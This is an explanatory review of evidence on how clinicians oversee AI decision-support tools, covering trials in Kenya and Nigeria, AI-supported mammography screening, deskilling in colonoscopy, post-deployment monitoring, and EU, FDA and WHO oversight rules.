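Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. For the second version, Penda's staff considered having the AI respond when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. They found that by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about reversing it, a problem that vignette studies do not capture. They moved the check earlier, to when the clinician finishes filling in a field.

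Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without this second version over 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Based on the published figures, roughly 29% of visits with AI had diagnostic errors, against 35% without, and 48% had treatment errors, against 55%. Among patients who answered follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. LLMs that graded the same visits found a 22% drop in treatment errors, larger than the physicians found, which is a reason not to let LLMs grade LLM-assisted work. Staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study.

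Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, for which physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, yet the physicians found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Of those 115 recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians left 62% of all the notes unchanged after seeing the AI's response, so they seem to have been reluctant to take its advice in general but not very good at screening out harmful advice.

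The 58% only approximates *b*, because some clinicians may have planned the harmful step before the AI recommended it. The review also found 118 records in which the clinician's first notes put the patient at risk and the final notes removed the risk completely. There were more benefits than harms, but one serious harm could outweigh several small corrections.

Penda's own quality team had audited 100 responses from the same version and found none unsafe among the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about one in 3,000. Either the advice had changed or, more likely, the two groups of reviewers defined harm differently. A hospital that asks staff to check an AI system they helped to build may get a reassuring answer because of how those staff define harm.

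### Physicians who examined the same patients

All the Kenyan ratings came from physicians who only read notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians also saw the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers assessed 660 patients. Each worker wrote a care plan, read an LLM's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined the patient, provided all treatment, and later judged both of the worker's plans without labels showing which was which.

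These workers were similar to the novice in the earlier examples. They had a three-year diploma aimed mainly at community outreach and basic care, and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. After reading the LLM's comments, they changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. They reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

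The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection also showed little improvement. The LLM led workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and they detected almost no additional cases.

University physicians who read the notes for 59 selected patients judged that the LLM's comments reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians on site saw a drop of four points for the same patients, which could be chance. Many of the disagreements concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The university physicians may have been better judges of long-term risk, or the physicians on site may have known which patients would not keep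 up the treatment. Either way, the better ratings in the Kenyan trial do not guarantee that the decisions suited the patients.

Abaluck and colleagues also used another LLM, GPT-5, to compare each recommendation with the treating physician's plan. Of the recommendations, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Based on the published averages, workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. If the physician's plan is taken as correct, *a* and *b* were almost equal, although here they apply to single recommendations, not whole diagnoses.

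Workers could also misapply good advice. In one case, the LLM's advice was to confirm that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker did the opposite, deleting the test and keeping the drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug happened to be right.

### Who reads each mammogram

Breast screening permits a stricter test, because programmes later learn which of the women they cleared turned out to have cancer. The studies differ in how much of the reading humans still do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study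 that kept both radiologists and gave them AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that added AI to two radiologists. A British study replaced the second radiologist with AI in a simulation, and France's Institut national du cancer has republished its abstract.

| | Human readers | What the AI does | Who decides on flagged mammograms |
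|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist at low or intermediate risk, two at high risk | Scores the risk and marks suspicious areas | Two radiologists together, in usual Swedish practice |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, with one or both using AI | Tags clearly normal mammograms and questions some that a radiologist has cleared | Both readers and a head radiologist |
| AI as third reader | Two radiologists who cannot see the AI's result | Reads every mammogram and flags suspicious ones itself | Both readers and a programme director, who can now see the AI's result |
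| AI as second reader | One radiologist | Takes the second radiologist's place | Human arbiters |

The Swedish practice in the table comes from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, which describes how a hospital there handles mammograms that either reader flags.

### One radiologist with AI in Sweden

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If workload means the number of readings, nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had only one human reader.

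Some of the extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed, so the main outcome was interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

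One radiologist with AI thus did at least about as well as two without it. This is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it does not show that radiologists are good at rejecting wrong advice. An interval cancer in the AI group could mean that the radiologist and the AI both missed the tumour, that the radiologist dismissed a correct mark from the AI, or that there was nothing yet to see. The overall rate counts all three together.

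### Alerts and normal tags in Germany

In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the AI, and the control group was the other 201,079. After adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the control group. It recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 per 1,000 in the control group.

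The study was not randomised, and its results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), so adjustment again reversed the direction of the difference. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for the mammograms it tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and got similar results with several methods, but MASAI avoided the problem by using random assignment.

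PRAIM's alerts followed the clinician-first order. When a radiologist read a mammogram as clear but the AI had rated it suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted cases went to the usual consensus conference, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the alert.

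Rejecting half of the alerts is not necessarily under-reliance, since about four in five of the accepted ones led to no cancer diagnosis. Only two to three years of follow-up will show whether the 1,156 rejected alerts included cancers. The Kenyan panel relied on opinion, so it could call a choice unjustified without waiting for follow-up.

The "normal" tags raise the opposite worry, that radiologists will look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 on those without a tag or alert. Among women whose mammograms the AI considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000), where the reading software did not show the tags. The lower rate in the AI group could reflect omission error, but the numbers of cancers are small. Radiologists also sent about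 5% of these women to the consensus conference in both groups, which suggests that the tags did not make them dismiss more cases.

### AI as an independent reader

The German study of AI as a third reader comes closest to measuring error overlap in practice, because the radiologists and the AI read each mammogram separately. Of the 115 cancers found in 15,356 women, both the AI and at least one radiologist flagged 92. Radiologists alone flagged 13, and the AI alone flagged 10. The number missed by both is unknown because those cancers have yet to appear.

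The cancers also differed in type, which a simple count would not show. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a lower-risk type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. The extra reader sent 861 more mammograms to the consensus meeting and led to 149 more recalls and ten more detected cancers.

In the British simulation, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 disputed cases from a set of 50,000 women whose later health was already known. With AI as the second reader, the final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. Imperial College London reported that the AI caused more disagreements, but the total workload still fell.

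The arbiters correctly rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who were later found to have cancer. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, the developer's own account, describes the same problem. Overruling the AI in these cases was under-reliance, measured against real outcomes. It also shows a weakness of the rule of disagreement, since a second human may miss the same tumour as the first.

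A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the AI at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging mammograms because the new data differed from the old. If the AI had already been one of only two readers, the programme might have noticed the problem through a change in recalls before it learned of any missed cancers.

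### Frequent errors and rare errors

Wrong advice lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial by roughly 28 percentage points on each flawed case. The clinical trials found no such harm, and screening improved. Differences in how often the AI was wrong explain much of this contrast. If 7.8% of advice were harmful, as in the Kenyan records, the same drop on each flawed case would lower the average score by about two points, which good advice on the other cases could easily outweigh.

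Clinicians with real patients may therefore be no better at rejecting bad advice than the people in the experiments. Of the harmful recommendations, 58% reached the Kenyan notes, which is close to the *b* of 54% from the eardrum experiment, though the two measures are not the same. How often clinicians receive bad advice does differ between practice and the experiments. When the AI is usually right, ignoring it becomes the more common mistake, as the red alerts suggest.

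The tasks also differ. A screening radiologist answers one narrow question thousands of times a year, and in PRAIM had to commit to an answer before an alert appeared. A clinical officer may see a feverish child, a rash and a painful knee within an hour, and has to gather the facts on which the AI's advice depends. MASAI's result and vignette experiments are both poor guides to how such a clinician would perform with an LLM.

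The trials also measure different outcomes from the experiments. Experiments count every wrong diagnosis, while the Kenyan trial counted one only if something went wrong within 14 days. Reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to the AI. But when an event does not occur in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, or roughly 1 in 1,560 for the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Penda's clinics handle over 1,000 visits a day, so the trial cannot rule out about four serious harms a week from the AI.

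Average results can also hide how the least experienced clinicians performed. The Kenyan trial's subgroup analyses divided patients by age, condition and time of visit, but did not compare new officers with experienced ones.

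## Observation after AI tools are in use

Trials usually end within months or a few years, but a hospital may use the same AI tool indefinitely. Over that time, clinicians could lose some of the skill they need to check its advice, or stop checking it. Most of the direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps (growths in the bowel, some of which become cancer). AI software marks suspected polyps on the screen. Because a clinic can switch the software off, researchers can test how well doctors find polyps without it.

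### Polyp detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

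Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of unaided colonoscopies (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Deskilling is one explanation, but several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have inspected the bowel faster, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, though more of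 them were men, which would raise it. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the two groups may have differed in that too.

Two centres accounted for most of the fall. By the published counts, detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one and from 29.4% to 21.0% at the other, but by only one and four points at the remaining two. The centres with the large drops had started with the highest rates. An unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The study had no centres without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

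The AI-assisted colonoscopies are also hard to interpret. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than they had found unaided before they began using AI, although earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or perhaps the endoscopists had become less careful on all days and the AI made up only part of the loss. If the second explanation is right, trials that compare AI days with AI-free days overstate the benefit of AI, because using it has already lowered detection on the AI-free days.

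The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so any extra adenomas missed were probably less dangerous ones. Sánchez describes the result as a signal from a single study. The Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to letters about it.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

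| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while it was in use. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from before it was introduced. The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level, which is outside that interval.

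Both results could still be right. The Norwegian study's 5 mm minimum would have excluded some of the small adenomas that the Polish endoscopists may have missed. The Norwegian endoscopists had also stopped using AI, while the Polish endoscopists still used it on some days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that detection may fall during exposure to AI and recover once it is removed. That would look more like relaxed attention than a lost skill, and it seems plausible for doctors with decades of practice. But a hospital that keeps using AI is closer to the Polish situation and would not see the recovery.

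Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in adenoma detection over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its rooms. Their analysis covered 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Endoscopists who had found many adenomas before the centre introduced AI kept a high detection rate in the rooms without it, and those who had found fewer showed no significant change.

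In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that endoscopists in this study had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues (2026) answered that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the AI was unlikely to have made a difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had not captured. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens their own result, because unmeasured differences between patients could also hide a fall in detection.

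All three studies measured what endoscopists could do without AI. Oversight requires a slightly different skill, noticing what the AI misses while it is running. A doctor could keep the ability to work without AI and still not use it when the AI is on.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish endoscopists had learned to search for polyps long before they had AI, but trainees may start with it. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, who cite the experiment in a letter on the Polish study, infer that the doctors were waiting for the software to mark polyps. They worry that trainees who work this way will not develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists.

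A hospital can detect a lost skill by comparing clinicians' results with their own earlier results. Trainees who never had the skill have no such earlier results, so the hospital has to compare them with similar trainees who learned without AI. Those trainees will become harder to find as AI spreads.

The Norwegian data come closest to this question. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but showed no clear sign of having learned from it. After the AI was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times what they had been before AI (0.79 to 1.34), even though they had been practising for about 17 months longer on average. There was no comparison group of trainees who never used AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved without it. Three of the seven also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Patients in that last phase were older and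 less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding a polyp more likely. The estimate does not adjust for these differences, so it could conceal a modest loss of skill.

Other data on trainees are limited. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, a retrospective study at one centre, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% without it. The sample was small, and the study did not measure whether trainees learned from using the AI. Okumura and colleagues cite a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reports that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

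Endoscopy departments count the polyps they find, but hospitals do not routinely measure how well junior doctors think of alternative diagnoses. That ability could decline, or never develop, without routine data showing it.

### Use and oversight after launch

More than 80% of American doctors use AI, according to American Medical Association figures in DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026). Their uses include questions about standards of care (39%) and diagnosis (17%). These figures do not cover training. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, told DHInsights that she worries about people using AI "without any prior training", but she was giving her impression rather than reporting a survey result.

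Hospitals may do little to check how doctors use AI. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check what it counted as a formal mechanism.

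His headline also overstates the finding. A paper about building and launching a tool may not mention the committee that later supervises it, so the lack of a report does not prove that no such mechanism existed. The sample is also small. Even if every paper had been complete and the 12 deployments were typical, finding no such mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to about one deployment in five having one.

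Other reviews suggest a wide gap in reporting. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, but only four recorded how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates between 12% and 38%. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on how to monitor these tools. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, a third were simulations, and only one was a guideline.

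Hospitals that want to monitor how clinicians use AI have few established methods to follow. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, summarises a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI after deployment, and little research on monitoring how people interact with it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, leaves measuring over-reliance and deskilling to future research.

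BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that keeping a "clinician in the loop" gives another task to people who are already short of time and attention.

### Why incidents are hard to find

The better-documented failures concern software that got worse or never worked well. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that a routine technical check found the algorithm's predictions had become seven percentage points worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Sánchez describes a sepsis model whose weakness routine clinical use had not revealed. It scored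 only 0.63 in an outside test of how well it separated patients with and without sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

It is much harder to document cases in which a particular clinician followed or ignored AI advice and a patient came to harm. Even the Pennsylvania example does not show how many of those oncologists would have had the conversation without the tool.

This is partly because medical records seldom show what the AI displayed, so a wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted looks like any other misdiagnosis. Running the same case through the software later may not reproduce the suggestion, because the developer may have updated it since. The Kenyan researchers could review harmful advice because they had both the AI's responses and the clinicians' notes. *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (Black Book Research,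 2026) describes a survey in which 76% of respondents reported gaps that prevented them from tracing a decision from the AI's input to the clinician's action, and 84% said their organisations did not record overrides consistently. These figures come from a press release by a market-research company and an AI advisory firm, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

AI incidents are also hard to track because, according to Gauci's summary of the NIST report, they have no agreed definition and no central system collects them. A hospital could record the same event as a software fault or a diagnostic error, or not record it at all.

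Clinicians may also fail to notice the AI's errors. DHInsights describes two experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI system wrongly labelled patients with an invented disease as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who saw the results judged it more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, the treatment had no effect in either group, and the doctors still did not recognise this. If doctors can keep believing a wrong label after seeing direct evidence against it, a hospital should not expect its staff to report most of the AI's errors.

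### What a hospital can measure

To investigate a decision, a hospital needs a log of the clinician's first diagnosis, the advice exactly as it appeared, the software version, whether the clinician opened the advice, and the final diagnosis. Software can automatically record everything except the first diagnosis, which the clinician has to type. Asking for it only in a random sample of cases would limit the extra work. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that feedback on AI errors should not add much to clinicians' workload.

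Reviewers then have to choose which cases to examine. Overrides may contain only a minority of the errors, although they are an obvious choice because the clinician and the AI openly disagree. The table applies the earlier worked example to 1,000 cases with two possible diagnoses. It compares the discerning clinician with one who has the same unaided accuracy but accepts nearly all of the AI's advice.

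| Per 1,000 cases | Discerning clinician | Accepts nearly all advice |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis differs from the AI's | 70 | 11 |
| Errors among these overrides | 42 | 7 |
| Final diagnosis agrees with the AI's | 930 | 989 |
| Errors among these agreements | 72 | 96 |

An audit of every override would find 42 of the discerning clinician's 114 errors but only 7 of the other clinician's 103, so it would reveal less about the clinician who most needs checking. A random sample of 100 cases in which the clinician agreed with the AI would contain about eight errors for the discerning clinician and ten for the other. Reviewers of these cases should form their own diagnosis before they see the clinician's and the AI's, since second readers tend to go along with a decision they can see.

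Override rates alone are ambiguous. A 12% rate could mean that clinicians are catching the AI's mistakes or that they are rejecting good advice, and a falling rate could mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

A hospital can measure vigilance more directly by inserting known errors, as Neely recommends. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less watchful when an AI system rarely makes mistakes, and occasional tests might counteract this. The tests must not affect a patient's treatment. With images, the hospital can mix past cases with known diagnoses into the reading list. With a live patient, the software would have to reveal that the advice was false before any order went through, which is riskier. The inserted errors should also resemble the software's real mistakes, or the results will not show how well clinicians catch those.

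Tests that use inserted errors are better at measuring a department than an individual clinician. If clinicians accept 27 of 50 inserted errors, the hospital can estimate an acceptance rate of 54%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. If each clinician saw only five errors, the hospital would learn very little about any one of them.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, another letter on the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling periods of practice with the AI off. They argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if clinicians spend the freed attention on other useful work and can still manage when the AI fails or misleads them.

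Measuring unaided performance takes many cases. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is more than all four Polish centres together contributed after they introduced AI. Patients examined without AI would also miss any benefit it provides. Testing endoscopists on the same recorded colonoscopies with known polyps would avoid both problems, but it would not test how well they steer the camera.

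## Laws and guidance that make the clinician review AI output

Hospitals have few tested ways to measure how well clinicians check AI advice, yet lawmakers and regulators already depend on that checking. European Union law makes it a duty of both the companies that develop medical AI and the hospitals that use it. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. The World Health Organization (WHO) wants a person to make the final decision. All of these rules depend on reviewers having abilities that junior clinicians may lack.

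### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI tools to be high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it. A hospital is usually a deployer.

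Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. People must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override it or shut it down. The provider must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for a person to act on.

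The article includes no test of whether that awareness protects anyone. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and Qazi's physicians had taken a course on LLMs, but wrong advice still misled both groups. Being able to override the AI helps only if the doctor can recognise the mistake.

Article 14 requires something like double reading when AI identifies a person remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no equivalent rule for medicine, where one clinician's review of a cancer diagnosis is enough.

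Article 26 sets out the hospital's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dennstädt and colleagues take this to mean that hospitals need staff who understand what AI can do and how it fails. That reading is reasonable, but the experiments with wrong advice suggest that knowing the disease matters at least as much. Because Article 26 does not define competence, a hospital could train every doctor in AI, believe it had complied, and still leave first-year residents to oversee advice about diseases they have never seen.

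The Act has a separate rule on AI literacy, which lawmakers weakened in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

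*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. Article 14, which is mainly about the provider's product, mentions automation bias, but Article 26, which covers deployers, does not. Yet the hospital, as deployer, decides how many patients a doctor sees in a shift, whether a senior colleague is available and, often, whether the doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The provider can put a warning on the screen but has no control over these conditions.

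Article 26 requires some of the monitoring that hospitals now seldom do. A hospital must watch how the system performs, report serious incidents, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use puts patients at risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Those logs might record the advice but would not include the clinician's own first diagnosis. Six months is also short for a missed cancer, which may take two years to discover.

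### When the EU rules apply to medical devices

Lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, so the 2028 date applies to AI that is a medical device, or part of one, if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same date for deployers' duties.

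| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product laws can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Many systems already in hospitals will stay outside the rules even after August 2028. If a company puts a system on the market before that date, the Act covers it only once the company significantly changes its design. The exemption also applies to new copies of the same model, so a private clinic could buy an image reader in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the design dates from 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline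 may apply to systems in many public hospitals.

The Commission could also limit Article 14 for medical devices where device law already gives patients equal protection. It cannot use that power to limit Article 26, so the hospital's duty to find competent overseers looks more secure than the provider's duty to design systems they can oversee.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply, but the Council and Parliament kept them within the Act's direct scope, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the argument to continue in the coming revision of the device regulations. Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for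 their obligations. Their guide, published in June 2026, still gives August 2026 as the deadline.

### Independent review under the FDA's guidance

In the United States, the clinician's ability to review AI advice helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, nonbinding interpretation of that exclusion. The FDA issued it on 29 January, replacing a version from three weeks earlier.

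Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exemption. The fourth, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes from the statute, is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA regulates decision-support software only if it does not qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

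In Europe, the clinician's review is an extra safeguard on software that regulators also control, whereas for exempt software in the United States it replaces the regulator's check. The test for exemption concerns whether the maker intends to let clinicians review the basis of the software's advice, so software can pass even if few of them ever do.

"Independent" has a weaker meaning here than in double reading, because the clinician can read the recommendation before looking at the reasons for it. Second readers of mammograms who could see the first decision were more likely to agree with a recall.

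To make the review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, it should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. How much this information helps depends on the advice. If software recommends an antibiotic because of a named guideline, the patient's kidney function and a penicillin allergy, a junior doctor can check all three in a few minutes. If an LLM suggests an unusual diagnosis, a description of its validation may show that it is usually right, but the doctor would have to work through the case again to find out whether it is right about this patient.

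Exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment options. Under the 2026 guidance, Hooper Lundy reports, the FDA will tolerate a single recommendation if it is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. A list leaves the clinician a choice, but the evidence that this makes it safer is doubtful, at least in diagnosis. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong first diagnosis more often when it headed a list of five than when it came alone, though the comparison is rough.

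Urgency can still count against a product. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that clinicians may be unable to independently review the basis of software used for time-critical decisions. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. Covington notes that the FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. A sepsis alert would probably qualify as time-critical, but a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses might not, even if a doctor reads it in a crowded emergency department.

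This part of the test comes closest to covering the reviewer's working conditions, but it does not include experience. The statute refers to a "health care professional", which covers both a first-year resident and a consultant.

### The World Health Organization's principle

WHO's position is ethical guidance without legal force. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026), WHO holds that AI should preserve clinicians' capacity for independent judgement and that "the final decision should remain with humans". WHO also asks for systems that clinicians can interpret well enough to act on.

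Clinicians can satisfy the second half of that principle without the first. The novice in the earlier worked example accepts nearly all of the AI's advice, right or wrong, but still makes every final decision. Gitau, who studies AI that classifies bone marrow cells, also worries that pathologists may lose skills if they leave the routine cells to the AI.

| Rule | Legal force | What it asks for | What it assumes about the reviewer |
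|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, from August 2028 for new medical devices | Systems that people can understand, override and stop | Can recognise a wrong output, and is safer for knowing about automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The same | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | The hospital can tell who is competent |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding interpretation of a statute | Software that lets the clinician review the basis of its advice | Has the time and knowledge to carry out that review |
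| WHO's autonomy principle | Non-binding | A person who makes the final decision | Still exercises independent judgement |

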